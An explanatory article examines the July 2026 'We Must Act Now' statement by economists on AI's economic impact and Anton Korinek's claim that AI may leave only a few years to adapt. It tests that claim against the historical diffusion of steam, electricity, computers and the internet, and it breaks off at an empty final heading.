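# The argument that AI leaves only a few years to adapt: the July 2026 "We Must Act Now" statement and the comparison with past technologies

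## What did the statement say, and who said that AI may give us only a few years?

"We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy" is a four-sentence open letter that economists and AI researchers released on 13 July 2026. The signatories warn that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start preparing at once.

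In the press release that accompanied the statement, the economist Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, and that AI may give only a few years. This is one of the most quoted lines from the launch, but it does not appear in the statement itself, and it goes further than anything the signatories signed.

### The four sentences

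The letter is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*, and the organisers arranged it as three numbered points.

The statement's first point is that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". Those ten years are the only figure in the letter, and they apply to how powerful AI becomes. The letter gives no date for effects on jobs or output.

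In their second point, the signatories write that more powerful AI "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy", larger than the Industrial Revolution and "unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They name one of the risks that could follow, "large-scale job displacement", and also mention the possibility of "major gains in living standards".

The statement's third point is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to work out what "transformative AI" would mean for the economy and to create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people and benefiting society.

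The Decoder's article *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* pointed out that the statement's warnings are all conditional: AI "may" become more powerful, the transformation "could" follow, and so "could" the job losses. The transformation also depends on AI first becoming much more powerful. An economist who thought the whole sequence had a one-in-five chance of happening could consistently sign. Only the last sentence, which uses "must", is unhedged. The signatories are therefore asking for definite action based on an uncertain forecast, and the statement leaves out the argument needed to judge whether that is reasonable.

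The statement's only historical comparison is to the Industrial Revolution, and it is a loose one. Historians usually date Britain's from about 1760 to about 1840. A transformation that took fifteen or twenty years would arguably still be "vastly shorter" than that, so it would fit the statement but not a forecast of "a few years".

The 88-word statement proposes no policy. Platformer, in *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, noted the lack of any specific ask, and Axios, in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, attributed the broad support to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague". In McKendrick (2026), *A Call For AI Clarity, From Leading Thinkers And Doers*, one finance chief says the statement "lacks teeth" because it calls for no specific action from companies. The long list of signatories shows that many economists take the possibility seriously, but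 because the text is short and conditional, their support shows very little about how likely they think it is or how soon they expect it.

### Organisers and signatories

Four economists organised the letter. Erik Brynjolfsson is a professor at Stanford University and directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which published the press release. Ajay Agrawal is a professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Tom Cunningham is a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

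Accounts of Korinek's role at Anthropic vary. Reuters, in *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), says he joined the company's economic research team in March, while the law firm CMS, in *We Must Act Now* (2026), calls him a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The most specific description is from his own university, where Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, calls him head of Transformative AI Economic Studies. So the economist who gave a figure for the time left was working for a company that sells AI. That is a reason to look for support elsewhere, though it doesn't make the figure wrong, and the press release disclosed his leave in the same sentence as the remark.

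The reported number of signatories on the day of release was about 200. The organisers' release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), gives "more than 200", while the Washington Examiner's *Top economists and AI leaders warn of 'unprecedented transformation'* gives "almost 200". The list grew quickly. McKendrick reported close to 1,800 endorsements in Forbes on 15 July, and Axios reported the same week that the total was approaching 2,000. Most of the reporting on who signed concerns the first 200 or so, so less information is available about the later signatories.

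Reports also differ on the number of Nobel laureates. The press release gives sixteen, as does the Associated Press story that ABC News carried as *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Reuters, whose story appeared early that morning, counted fifteen. China Daily reported "over a dozen" in *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026). A late signature or a miscount might explain the difference. Sixteen is the better figure to use because it comes from the organisers.

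The laureates include Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Michael Spence, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman, Christopher Pissarides and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The signatories hold a wide range of political views. Axios named Krugman, on the left, alongside Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen, on the right, and highlighted people who have held public office, such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known AI researchers, also signed, though they have often disagreed about the dangers of AI.

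Signatories from the AI companies include Jeff Dean of Google, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their employers were taking a softer line in public at the time. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that weekend that he was "pretty sure" AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, did not sign. In April he had made a bolder speed comparison than anyone in the press release, saying that artificial general intelligence would amount to "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed".

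Brynjolfsson stressed that some economists had changed their views. "There's been a notable change in the profession," he told the New York Times, in remarks that Platformer quoted. Acemoglu and Johnson, for example, had long played down the threat to jobs. Brynjolfsson said he wanted economists and policymakers to take AI's disruptive potential more seriously. But economists disagreed about how AI would affect employment. When the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists a month before the letter, eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

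### Who said "only a few years"

The press release includes six comments, one each from the four organisers, Spence and Acemoglu, and their points differ. Acemoglu wants to "redirect" AI so that it benefits workers. Agrawal worries that today's political and economic institutions suit a world without cheap, accurate machine prediction. Spence stresses how uncertain the size and timing of the effects are. Only Korinek compares AI with particular earlier technologies, and only he says how much time there is to adapt.

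"Steam, electricity, and computers each gave societies decades to adapt," he says there. "AI may give us only a few years." He adds that societies cannot improvise their institutions halfway through the change, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". In this original wording, he hedges the claim about AI with "may" but states the claim about the past without qualification.

Brynjolfsson had said something similar in the spring, in a New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. He said that technological advances "sometimes take decades" to show up as higher productivity, and added, "I don't think it's going to be decades this time." He was forecasting when the gains will arrive, while Korinek was talking about how long people and institutions have to get ready. The claims are related, but someone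 could accept Brynjolfsson's forecast and still think that societies adapt faster than they used to.

Some press reports soon failed to separate Korinek's remark clearly from the letter. Reuters correctly attributed the words to him but placed them directly after its summary of the letter and did not mention the press release. China Daily reported that he had made the remark "in a statement", which readers could easily take to mean the letter itself. Gizmodo's *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution* (Wright, 2026) went furthest, attributing one organiser's interpretation to all of the some 200 signatories. It quoted the letter's line about a vastly shorter time frame, then explained that, "in other words", humanity had decades to adjust to industrialization and the signatories warn that there will be no such buffer this time. The Next Web kept the two separate,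 crediting the remark to Korinek and placing it in the organisers' announcement.

Acemoglu signed the letter while still doubting that AI will move as fast as its promoters claim, according to The Next Web. Signing the letter does not by itself mean that he or any other signatory supports the claim of "only a few years". Buie-Moltz adds that the statement reflects the views of its individual signatories and is one contribution to an unsettled debate.

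Readers may see the internet added to Korinek's list of past technologies, but he did not name it in the press release or in the version he posted on the social network X, as CMS quoted it. Searches of the web and of news coverage found no account of the letter that includes it, so the longer version has no known source. The most likely explanation is that somebody filled out the list from memory, since standard lists of transformative technologies include the internet. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), for example, named electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet in a blog post, and remarked that such technologies often take decades to realise their potential. The addition matters because the internet spread much faster than steam did, which makes it harder to argue that societies always had decades to adapt.

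A second line from the press release was also misattributed, this time to Korinek instead of Cunningham. The Next Web and The Decoder correctly credit Cunningham with "We are driving in the fog", but Fortune's report, Lichtenberg (2026), *We are driving in the fog*, credits Korinek. The error obscures a difference in emphasis between the two organisers. Cunningham says it is extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next, while Korinek gives a rough estimate of how much time there is.

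### What the words mean

Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples of a *general-purpose technology*. The Economist's *The AI boom* describes this as an innovation that can raise productivity across many industries and occupations. Economists normally add that such a technology keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as the electric motor led to new machine tools and household appliances. In his comparison, Korinek assumes that AI is a general-purpose technology too, and few economists on either side dispute this.

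*Transformative AI*, the phrase in the letter's last sentence, means AI powerful enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A general-purpose technology can have a much smaller effect, as computers arguably have.

Four more terms specify what is supposed to be fast. Suppose a new AI system can prepare an ordinary tax return without mistakes. That is a *capability*, whether or not anybody uses it. *Adoption* is the share of accountants and taxpayers who use the system, and how much of their work they give it. If accounting firms then handle more returns per employee or hire fewer juniors, that is an *economic effect*. *Adjustment* is how people and institutions respond, such as students choosing other courses, firms redesigning the junior job, or a legislature changing the rules on unemployment insurance.

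Each step can lag far behind the one before, and people who argue about AI's speed often have different steps in mind. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who did not sign the letter, compared five measures of how "exposed" jobs are to AI. Lichtenberg reports that two of them use records of what workers do with AI products. The other three use expert judgement, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and AI skills mentioned in job advertisements, respectively. These three give systematically higher figures because they don't account for whether anyone has adopted the technology or would find it worth the cost. The five measures differ most on the jobs that people tend to call endangered, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

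Forecasts show a similar gap between AI's expected capabilities and its expected effect on growth. Economists in a survey that InvestmentNews covered in *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* were confident that AI would become very capable, but their median forecast for economic growth through 2030 was 2.5 percent a year, barely above the recent norm.

The letter starts with capability, moves to economic effects and ends with a call for adjustment, without mentioning adoption. Korinek's remark is about the time available for adjustment. Wladawsky-Berger notes that after electric power arrived in the early 1880s, companies took about four decades to work out how to rebuild their factories around it. The slow rebuilding was itself much of the adaptation and also the reason the wider economy changed slowly, so Korinek's word "gave" is misleading if it suggests a grace period.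 For AI to leave only a few years, the systems would have to improve quickly and firms would have to put them to work much faster than earlier firms did with electric motors, while schools, laws and social insurance failed to keep up.

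## How does the argument from speed to early action run?

The signatories want action now because AI may move fast, but neither the statement nor the press release spells out why the one follows from the other. The organisers have given most of the reasoning elsewhere, in talks, interviews and research papers. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI systems may become radically more capable within ten years.
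2. If they do, large effects on output, jobs and wages may follow within years, not decades.
3. Workers, firms, schools, legislatures and social insurance adjust slowly.
4. So preparation has to begin before anyone can be certain that the effects are coming.

The claims about capability and economic effects stay close to the statement, though "within years" is narrower than the statement's wording. The statement does not include the claim that adjustment is slow, but the argument depends on it. If laws and careers could change as quickly as software, a faster transformation would mostly bring the benefits sooner.

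The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that people can already do something useful, and that doing it now does less harm than acting too late. The economist John Cochrane rejects this, objecting that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", as Axios reported.

### What each step rests on

*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) supports the claim about capability with rising investment and forecasts. In 2020 the median forecaster on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, expected AI to outperform most people on a broad range of cognitive and physical tasks in 2062. The median date moved to 2042 by 2022 and to 2032 by late 2024. This shift of thirty years in about four shows that AI surprised the forecasters, but it also suggests that the exact date is unreliable.

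In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) added that the computing power companies use to train the leading models is growing more than fourfold a year, and the efficiency of the algorithms 2.5-fold. Together, these gains increase effective computing power at least tenfold a year. The figures don't measure how much useful ability each tenfold increase produces.

On economic effects, Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected social change to resemble other exponential processes, slow at first and then sudden. If the share of jobs lost to AI doubled every year, to take a hypothetical case, it would rise from 1 percent, which is easy to overlook in national statistics, to 16 percent in four years. But the comparison with exponential processes is an analogy, and technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve that flattens as the easy uses run out.

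Acemoglu worries about AI's speed but expects only a small gain in productivity. In remarks that China Daily carried, he said that if AI did something equivalent to what robots did in manufacturing, but "in a more compressed time period", it would be "really costly for people's livelihoods". Three weeks before the letter came out, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by only about 0.55 percent over a decade. These views are consistent because a technology can put many people out of work within a few years and still add little to total output. A signatory can therefore worry about speed without predicting another Industrial Revolution.

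Agrawal gives the fullest reason in the press release for expecting slow adjustment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab quotes him warning against relying on "institutional scaffolding that was optimized for a pre-high-fidelity-prediction world". Korinek gave more concrete examples in an interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine (Sablik 2025, *Anton Korinek*). He said that labour provides roughly two-thirds of income and probably more than two-thirds of tax revenue. A sudden fall in wages would therefore shrink the government's revenue just as more people needed its help. He also feared that schools may be training the equivalent of the spinners and weavers of the early Industrial Revolution.

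Brynjolfsson calls the result a "mismatch". He told the New York Times, as quoted by Platformer, that he worried "we're not going to be ready for the tsunami that's coming". Three of the four organisers had already written *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which lists the transition as one of nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary, they asked how a "speed mismatch" between AI and complementary factors, such as skills and ways of organising work, would affect the rollout.

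Fast effects and slow adjustment are in tension, because if firms are slow to reorganise, AI's effects arrive later and everybody else has more time to adapt. In a 2025 keynote reported by Techcouver, Agrawal himself compared the redesign that AI needs to the rebuilding of factories for electricity. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a model in which even "genius"-level AI is underused at first because managers are slow to change how work is done.

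The argument works only if firms change quickly enough for AI to affect employment while unemployment insurance, tax systems and university courses lag behind. This is possible, since a company can stop hiring junior accountants without waiting for a legislature. But an economist can't show it just by saying that "society adapts slowly", because society includes firms, and the argument depends on firms adapting quickly.

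### Four speeds behind "a few years"

AI capability, adoption, economic effects and adjustment each move at their own speed, and "a few years" could describe any of them. Korinek has used similar figures for how soon AI might match human abilities and for how long economists have to do research. In an April 2025 talk summarised by the Darden School of Business, he set out three scenarios for capability: AI gives only a modest boost, much as the internet did; AI matches human abilities over 10 to 20 years; or it does so within two to five. The AI companies' predictions were closest to the fastest scenario, and he said it was "crunch time" if they proved right. Later that year he told Sablik that economists might have only "a couple of years left" to find answers if the aggressive predictions were true.

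Adoption within a few years could mean that most employees have tried an AI system, or that firms have rebuilt their operations around one, which takes much longer. In an undated interview with the Complexity Science Hub, Korinek said that AI's overall economic impact was still relatively minor because organisations were working out how to use it. General-purpose systems had then been publicly available for less than two years, and they could do much more than organisations had found uses for.

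Estimates of the economic effect differ most. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a scenario paper by Anthropic's economists, including Korinek, that treats capability, adoption and the automation of tasks as separate inputs. In its extreme scenario, US output in 2030 is 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 percent. Total labour income barely changes, because labour receives a smaller share of a larger economy, but particular workers could still lose heavily. Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund, suggests in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI could add about half a percentage point to global growth each year over the next decade. Output would then be about 5 percent higher after ten years than without AI. She adds that technological transformations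 "rarely happen overnight".

Korinek has also warned that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, according to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. That estimate depends on AI first taking over the research, so the three years cannot be counted from today.

Korinek's "only a few years" in the press release refers to the time available to adjust. The argument works only if adjusting takes longer than that. Three years would be ample time to rewrite a company's hiring policy but far too little to retrain a large part of the workforce.

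### Why not wait for certainty?

Korinek answers in the press release that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Whether he is right depends more on how much warning comes before the damage than on how long the whole transformation takes. Suppose a new system of wage insurance takes four years to design, pass and build. Governments can wait for convincing evidence of job losses if it appears six years before the worst of them, but not if it appears only two years before. A twenty-year transformation could still give little warning if most of its effects came near the end.

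Warning may come late. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a survey of the literature, describes the *productivity J-curve*, in which firms may have to invest heavily in reorganising before measured gains appear, and official figures miss that investment at first. A government that waited for productivity statistics might therefore learn of the change only after firms had made it. Lichtenberg reported that Brynjolfsson told Fortune the danger to jobs shows up only once researchers separate workers by age and by how exposed their tasks are to AI. That is a reason to collect better data, which would give earlier warning.

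The argument can still hold when the dates are deeply uncertain. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek acknowledged this uncertainty and argued that the possible consequences were large enough for economists to study anyway. That reasoning works well for research, which is cheap, but it gives much weaker support to policies that are expensive or hard to reverse, because the case for them depends heavily on how likely the fast scenario is.

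Korinek's own proposal reflects that difference. He told Sablik that governments should prepare plans for several scenarios, including the radical ones, and activate the right plan once they see how AI has progressed. A safety net could work similarly. In a collection of essays from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the labour economist Ioana Marinescu proposes one that adapts as labour-market disruption accelerates, according to McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. Legislators could agree on such a scheme even if they disagreed about whether it would ever have to expand.

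Steering, which means deliberately influencing which kinds of AI companies develop, is harder to postpone. Korinek's Bank of England slides include a result from his work with Joseph Stiglitz that steering technology towards uses that raise workers' incomes becomes less powerful, and also less desirable, as labour's role in the economy declines. A government that waits until AI has replaced most workers would lose much of the benefit of steering. Another response is to slow adoption. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption can be best for society when the harms are uncertain and the adopters do not bear all of them. Slower adoption would give institutions more time but would delay the benefits.

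### An illustrative example: retirement

Simple arithmetic shows why the same loss of jobs can be manageable at one speed and painful at another. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose AI eliminates 20 percent of today's jobs, everyone works for 40 years, and workers' ages are evenly spread. Then one worker in 40, or 2.5 percent, retires each year.

Spread over 40 years, the loss is 0.5 percentage points a year. Employers could make that cut by leaving one in five retirees' posts empty, without dismissing anybody. Spread over five years, the same loss is 4 points a year. Even if employers replaced no retirees, they would still have to dismiss 1.5 percent of the original workforce each year, or 7.5 percent in total. They would also have no openings for young people during those five years.

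In this example, retirement could absorb the transformation only if it took at least eight years, which is 20 percent divided by 2.5 percent a year. If employers kept giving half of the vacated posts to newcomers, it would have to take at least sixteen. Retirement could therefore absorb a twenty-year transformation, which the statement's wording allows, but not one that took "a few years".

The example leaves out new jobs, which would reduce the net loss. According to another article from the Darden School of Business, Korinek has said that computing advanced slowly enough in past decades for labour markets to keep up by creating new jobs. The example also leaves out job changes, which far outnumber retirements in a year. Some displaced workers could therefore move into posts that others had left, if employers still wanted to fill them.

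Uneven job losses would make adjustment harder. If the whole loss fell on occupations that employ 40 percent of workers, half of the jobs in those occupations would disappear, and retirements would take twenty years to absorb the loss. Research that Agrawal and colleagues summarise found that many American workers who are highly exposed to AI are well placed to adapt, but that 7.2 million are not. Those workers are concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs.

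### Evidence that would support or defeat each step

1. Capability would be growing as the argument assumes if AI systems took on longer and more varied paid work each year, with fewer errors. Several years in which extra computing power brought little improvement on such work would count heavily against it. Test scores are weaker evidence, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues wanted economists to check how far they correspond to economic usefulness.

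2. Fast economic effects would show up as firms reorganising around AI, followed within a few years by higher output per worker and by changes in wages or employment in the affected occupations. If capability kept rising for years while those measures barely moved, this step would fail. A 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the view of AI as a "normal technology" unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems improving themselves. Clear evidence of such self-improvement would therefore strengthen the case for fast effects, though not settle it.

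3. Slow adjustment would be the right assumption if displaced workers spent years unemployed or on lower pay, and if reforms took longer than the job losses they were meant to address. Quick re-employment would count against it, as would rapid legislation. The US Congress expanded unemployment benefits within weeks when the pandemic struck in 2020, although many states then struggled to pay them on time.

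4. The case for preparing before certainty would be strong if useful measures took longer to build than the likely warning time, and if they were worth having even should AI progress slowly. Reliable early warnings combined with policies that governments could introduce at short notice would defeat it. So would evidence that acting early tends to block large benefits or to prepare for the wrong problem.

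## How long did steam, electricity, computers and the internet take?

Korinek's "decades" are about right for the three technologies he named. Steam took 80 to 100 years to go from first practical use to a clear rise in national productivity in Britain. By the same measure, electricity took about 40 years in the United States, and computers took between 20 and 45, depending on which machine counts as the first. The internet spread faster than any of them. But much of each delay came before the technology was cheap or good enough to be worth reorganising for. Some local transitions were also very short, even though the national ones were long.

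### Steam: a weak and expensive engine

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Roots of Progress (2024) explains that its back-and-forth motion suited a pump but could not turn a millstone. The engine also burned so much fuel that it was economical only where coal was cheap. At first, the best way to run a factory on steam was to use the engine to pump water back upstream of a water wheel.

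James Watt patented a much more efficient steam engine in 1769, but Britain continued to get more power from water than from steam for another sixty years. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam power and 120,000 of water power in 1800. Steam did not catch up until 1830, when each provided 160,000 horsepower.

Cost explains most of this. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines burned far less coal but needed better boilers, and they did not pay in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. The yearly cost per horsepower then fell to about £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870.

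Crafts measured steam's effect on the economy through growth accounting, which splits growth in output per worker by cause. Steam contributed because each worker had more steam power to use, which Crafts weighted by the steam engine's share of national income, and because that power became cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910 the yearly cost of a horsepower fell by £3.9 in constant prices, and by 1910 Britain was using 9.66 million horsepower. The lower cost therefore saved about £37.7 million a year, or 1.84 percent of GDP, which works out to roughly 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the forty years.

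Steam, including railways, added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, then fell to 0.21. Railways supplied most of the gain in both periods between 1830 and 1870. Crafts put the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years, while the abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after the engine. The two figures are consistent if the 80 years run to about 1850, when steam's best two decades began, and the hundred to about 1870, when they ended.

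The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as factories clustering in cities once they no longer needed a river for power. Crafts thought those benefits were also larger after 1850, so including them would not move the peak earlier. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services apart from transport hardly used any.

### Electricity: factories built around a shaft

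Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a motor probably first drove factory machinery a year later, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). By 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, cites these figures in discussing "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), in which the economist Paul David used electricity's slow start to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

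The main obstacle was the building. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned steel shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

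Early motors changed very little of this. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put electric motors in the basement near the steam engines they were replacing, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but the weaving did not change.

Engineers next gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. This arrangement, called unit drive, made the ceiling shafts unnecessary. Firms could build lighter, single-storey factories and place machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest. The large gains came from these changes, and a firm had to build a new factory to get most of them.

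David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, blamed much of the delay on old plants that still worked and were not worth scrapping. The investment boom of the 1920s removed that obstacle. By then, large regional utilities had also made electricity cheaper, from about 1914 to 1917, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had pushed up industrial wages. Relative to other prices, those wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier.

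Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5 percent a year, after three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. This growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Wages, investment and power prices were all changing at the same time, so the forty years can't be attributed to electric motors alone. The surge might have come sooner with lower electricity prices or an earlier building boom.

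### Computers: Solow's paradox

The US Census Bureau received one of the first commercial computers in 1951. Thirty-six years later, in 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This became known as Solow's paradox. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) quotes the remark when comparing AI with earlier technologies.

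Growth in output per hour in American business outside farming did eventually pick up, from 1.4 percent a year between 1974 and 1990 to 2.4 percent between 1996 and 2001, in the figures Crafts used. In *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024), Ben-Ishai, Dean and four colleagues, all of whom work for Google or its parent company, credit information and communications technology with a key part in that recovery. They add that its effect weakened again in the decade before the pandemic, and that putting a technology to use takes "decades of combinatorial innovation".

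In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts doubted that there had been much of a paradox and thought the puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. He attributes 0.68 percentage points of yearly productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, half the total, to computers, software and telecommunications. Computers were already contributing when Solow made his remark, but growth from other sources was so weak that the total looked poor. Steam's contribution never exceeded 0.38 points. American statisticians make large adjustments for the improving quality of computers, and Crafts estimated that this explains nearly 0.2 points of the gap between computers and steam, but computers are still ahead without it.

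Two things held the contribution down before 1995. Firms did not yet have many computers or much software and telecommunications gear, which together earned only 3.3 percent of business income between 1974 and 1990. They also had to change how they worked. A company that put a computer on every desk but kept the same forms and layers of approval was like the Taftville mill with its motors in the basement. Crafts cited company-level research by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt suggesting that the gains from reorganising might be substantial, but noted that nobody had yet measured them convincingly for the whole economy. The delay is an example of the productivity J-curve.

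### The internet: a network that used the telephone's wires

The internet needed much less new infrastructure. Most of its early home users already owned a personal computer and had a telephone line, so they needed only a modem and a subscription. Telephone companies had spent a century laying the wires. Electricity, by contrast, required new power stations, and cars required roads, fuel and repair shops.

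International figures fit this explanation, though they do not prove it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, estimates how long 31 technologies took to reach the average country after their invention. The telephone took 51 years, electricity 49, the personal computer 14 and the internet 6. Each generation of mobile network also arrived sooner than the last, with 2G taking 8 years, 3G 7 and 4G 2. For the later generations, operators could fit new equipment to masts they already had, and their customers already carried phones.

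A technology doesn't spread quickly just because it is new. Solar power took 56 years, counting from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, and electric cars took 37. Solar cells were very expensive for most of that time, and electric cars needed better batteries and places to charge. AI chatbots are much more like the internet than the electric car, because people reach them through phones and browsers they already use. Robots don't have that advantage, and neither does an AI system that has to work with a hospital's forty-year-old records software.

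### Do newer technologies spread sooner?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) is the best-known cross-country study of how long new technologies take to spread. It covers 15 technologies, including ships, railways, telephones, electricity, steelmaking and the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. For most of these technologies, nobody recorded the year each country started using them, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of the growth curve. In their model, use of a technology climbs steeply after it arrives and then flattens out, so a country whose curve is still steep when others have flattened must have started later.

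For steam and motor ships, the method gives starting dates of 1813 in the United States (25 years after the first American steamboat patent), 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Comin and Hobijn left out about a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology because the method gave implausible or imprecise dates for them.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) reports an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. An earlier version of the paper put the average at 47 years and the median at 35, because some very slow cases pull the average up. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost as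 steep before 1950 as after it, so digital technology cannot have started it.

Projecting that straight line onto AI would be a mistake. Starting from a 14-year lag for the personal computer, invented in 1973, the lag would have reached zero in about 2006, and Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot go on forever. Fink and colleagues fit a curve that never reaches zero, in which the lag shrinks by about 1.1 percent for each year later a technology is invented. Extended to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the curve gives a typical lag of about eight years. The exact figure is not very reliable, because their abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, while the only two in their results from that period, 3G and 4G, took 7 years and 2 years.

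These adoption lags end when a technology arrives in a country, and it may take decades more for most firms to use it. For this reason, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, which covers 25 technologies and finds an average lag of 42 years, treats how intensively countries use a technology as a separate question. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have about half as intensively as rich ones do. There is good evidence that inventions now reach new countries in years rather than decades, but this doesn't show that firms reorganise any faster once they have them.

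### Where the clock starts

The table lists the main dates. Those for computers and the internet show when each had arrived in half of the countries studied, which is an earlier milestone than the ones used for steam and electricity.

| Technology | First practical use | Wide adoption | Visible productivity gains | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1712 (Newcomen) or 1769 (Watt's patent) | 1830, level with water power | After 1830, strongest 1850–70 | Roots of Progress; Crafts |
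| Electricity, US factories | 1883 | About 1919, half of factory power | 1919–29 | Devine; David and Wright |
| Personal computers | 1973 | In half of countries in under 15 years | 1996–2001, United States | Fink and colleagues; Comin and Hobijn; Crafts |
| Internet | 1983 | In half of countries in under 15 years | Not separable from computers | Fink and colleagues; Comin and Hobijn |

A different starting date can change any of these intervals a great deal. Steam's best two decades began about 140 years after Newcomen's engine and about 80 after Watt's patent, but only about ten after the Lancashire boiler made high pressure worthwhile in textile mills. Electricity's surge began 36 years after the first factory motor and within five years of the fall in power prices. For computers, the wait until 1996 was 45 years counting from the Census Bureau's machine and 23 counting from the first personal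 computer.

This matters for Korinek's comparison because he measures from different starting points. He counts the "decades" for steam and electricity from an early invention, but the "few years" for AI from 2026, seventy years after researchers named the field and almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. Counted from the field's beginnings, societies have already had decades to adapt to AI too.

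A fairer comparison would count from when each technology became good and cheap enough for ordinary firms to reorganise around it. Steam would then have taken nearly thirty years, from the new boiler to the end of its best period, and electricity about fifteen, from cheap power to the end of the 1920s. "A few years" would still be faster than either, but by much less than the usual dates imply. However, historians can identify the starting point only because they know what came next. A mill owner in 1842 could not have known that the new boiler mattered more than the previous half-century of improvements, and economists disagree about whether AI has reached the equivalent point.

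### Did societies really get decades to adapt?

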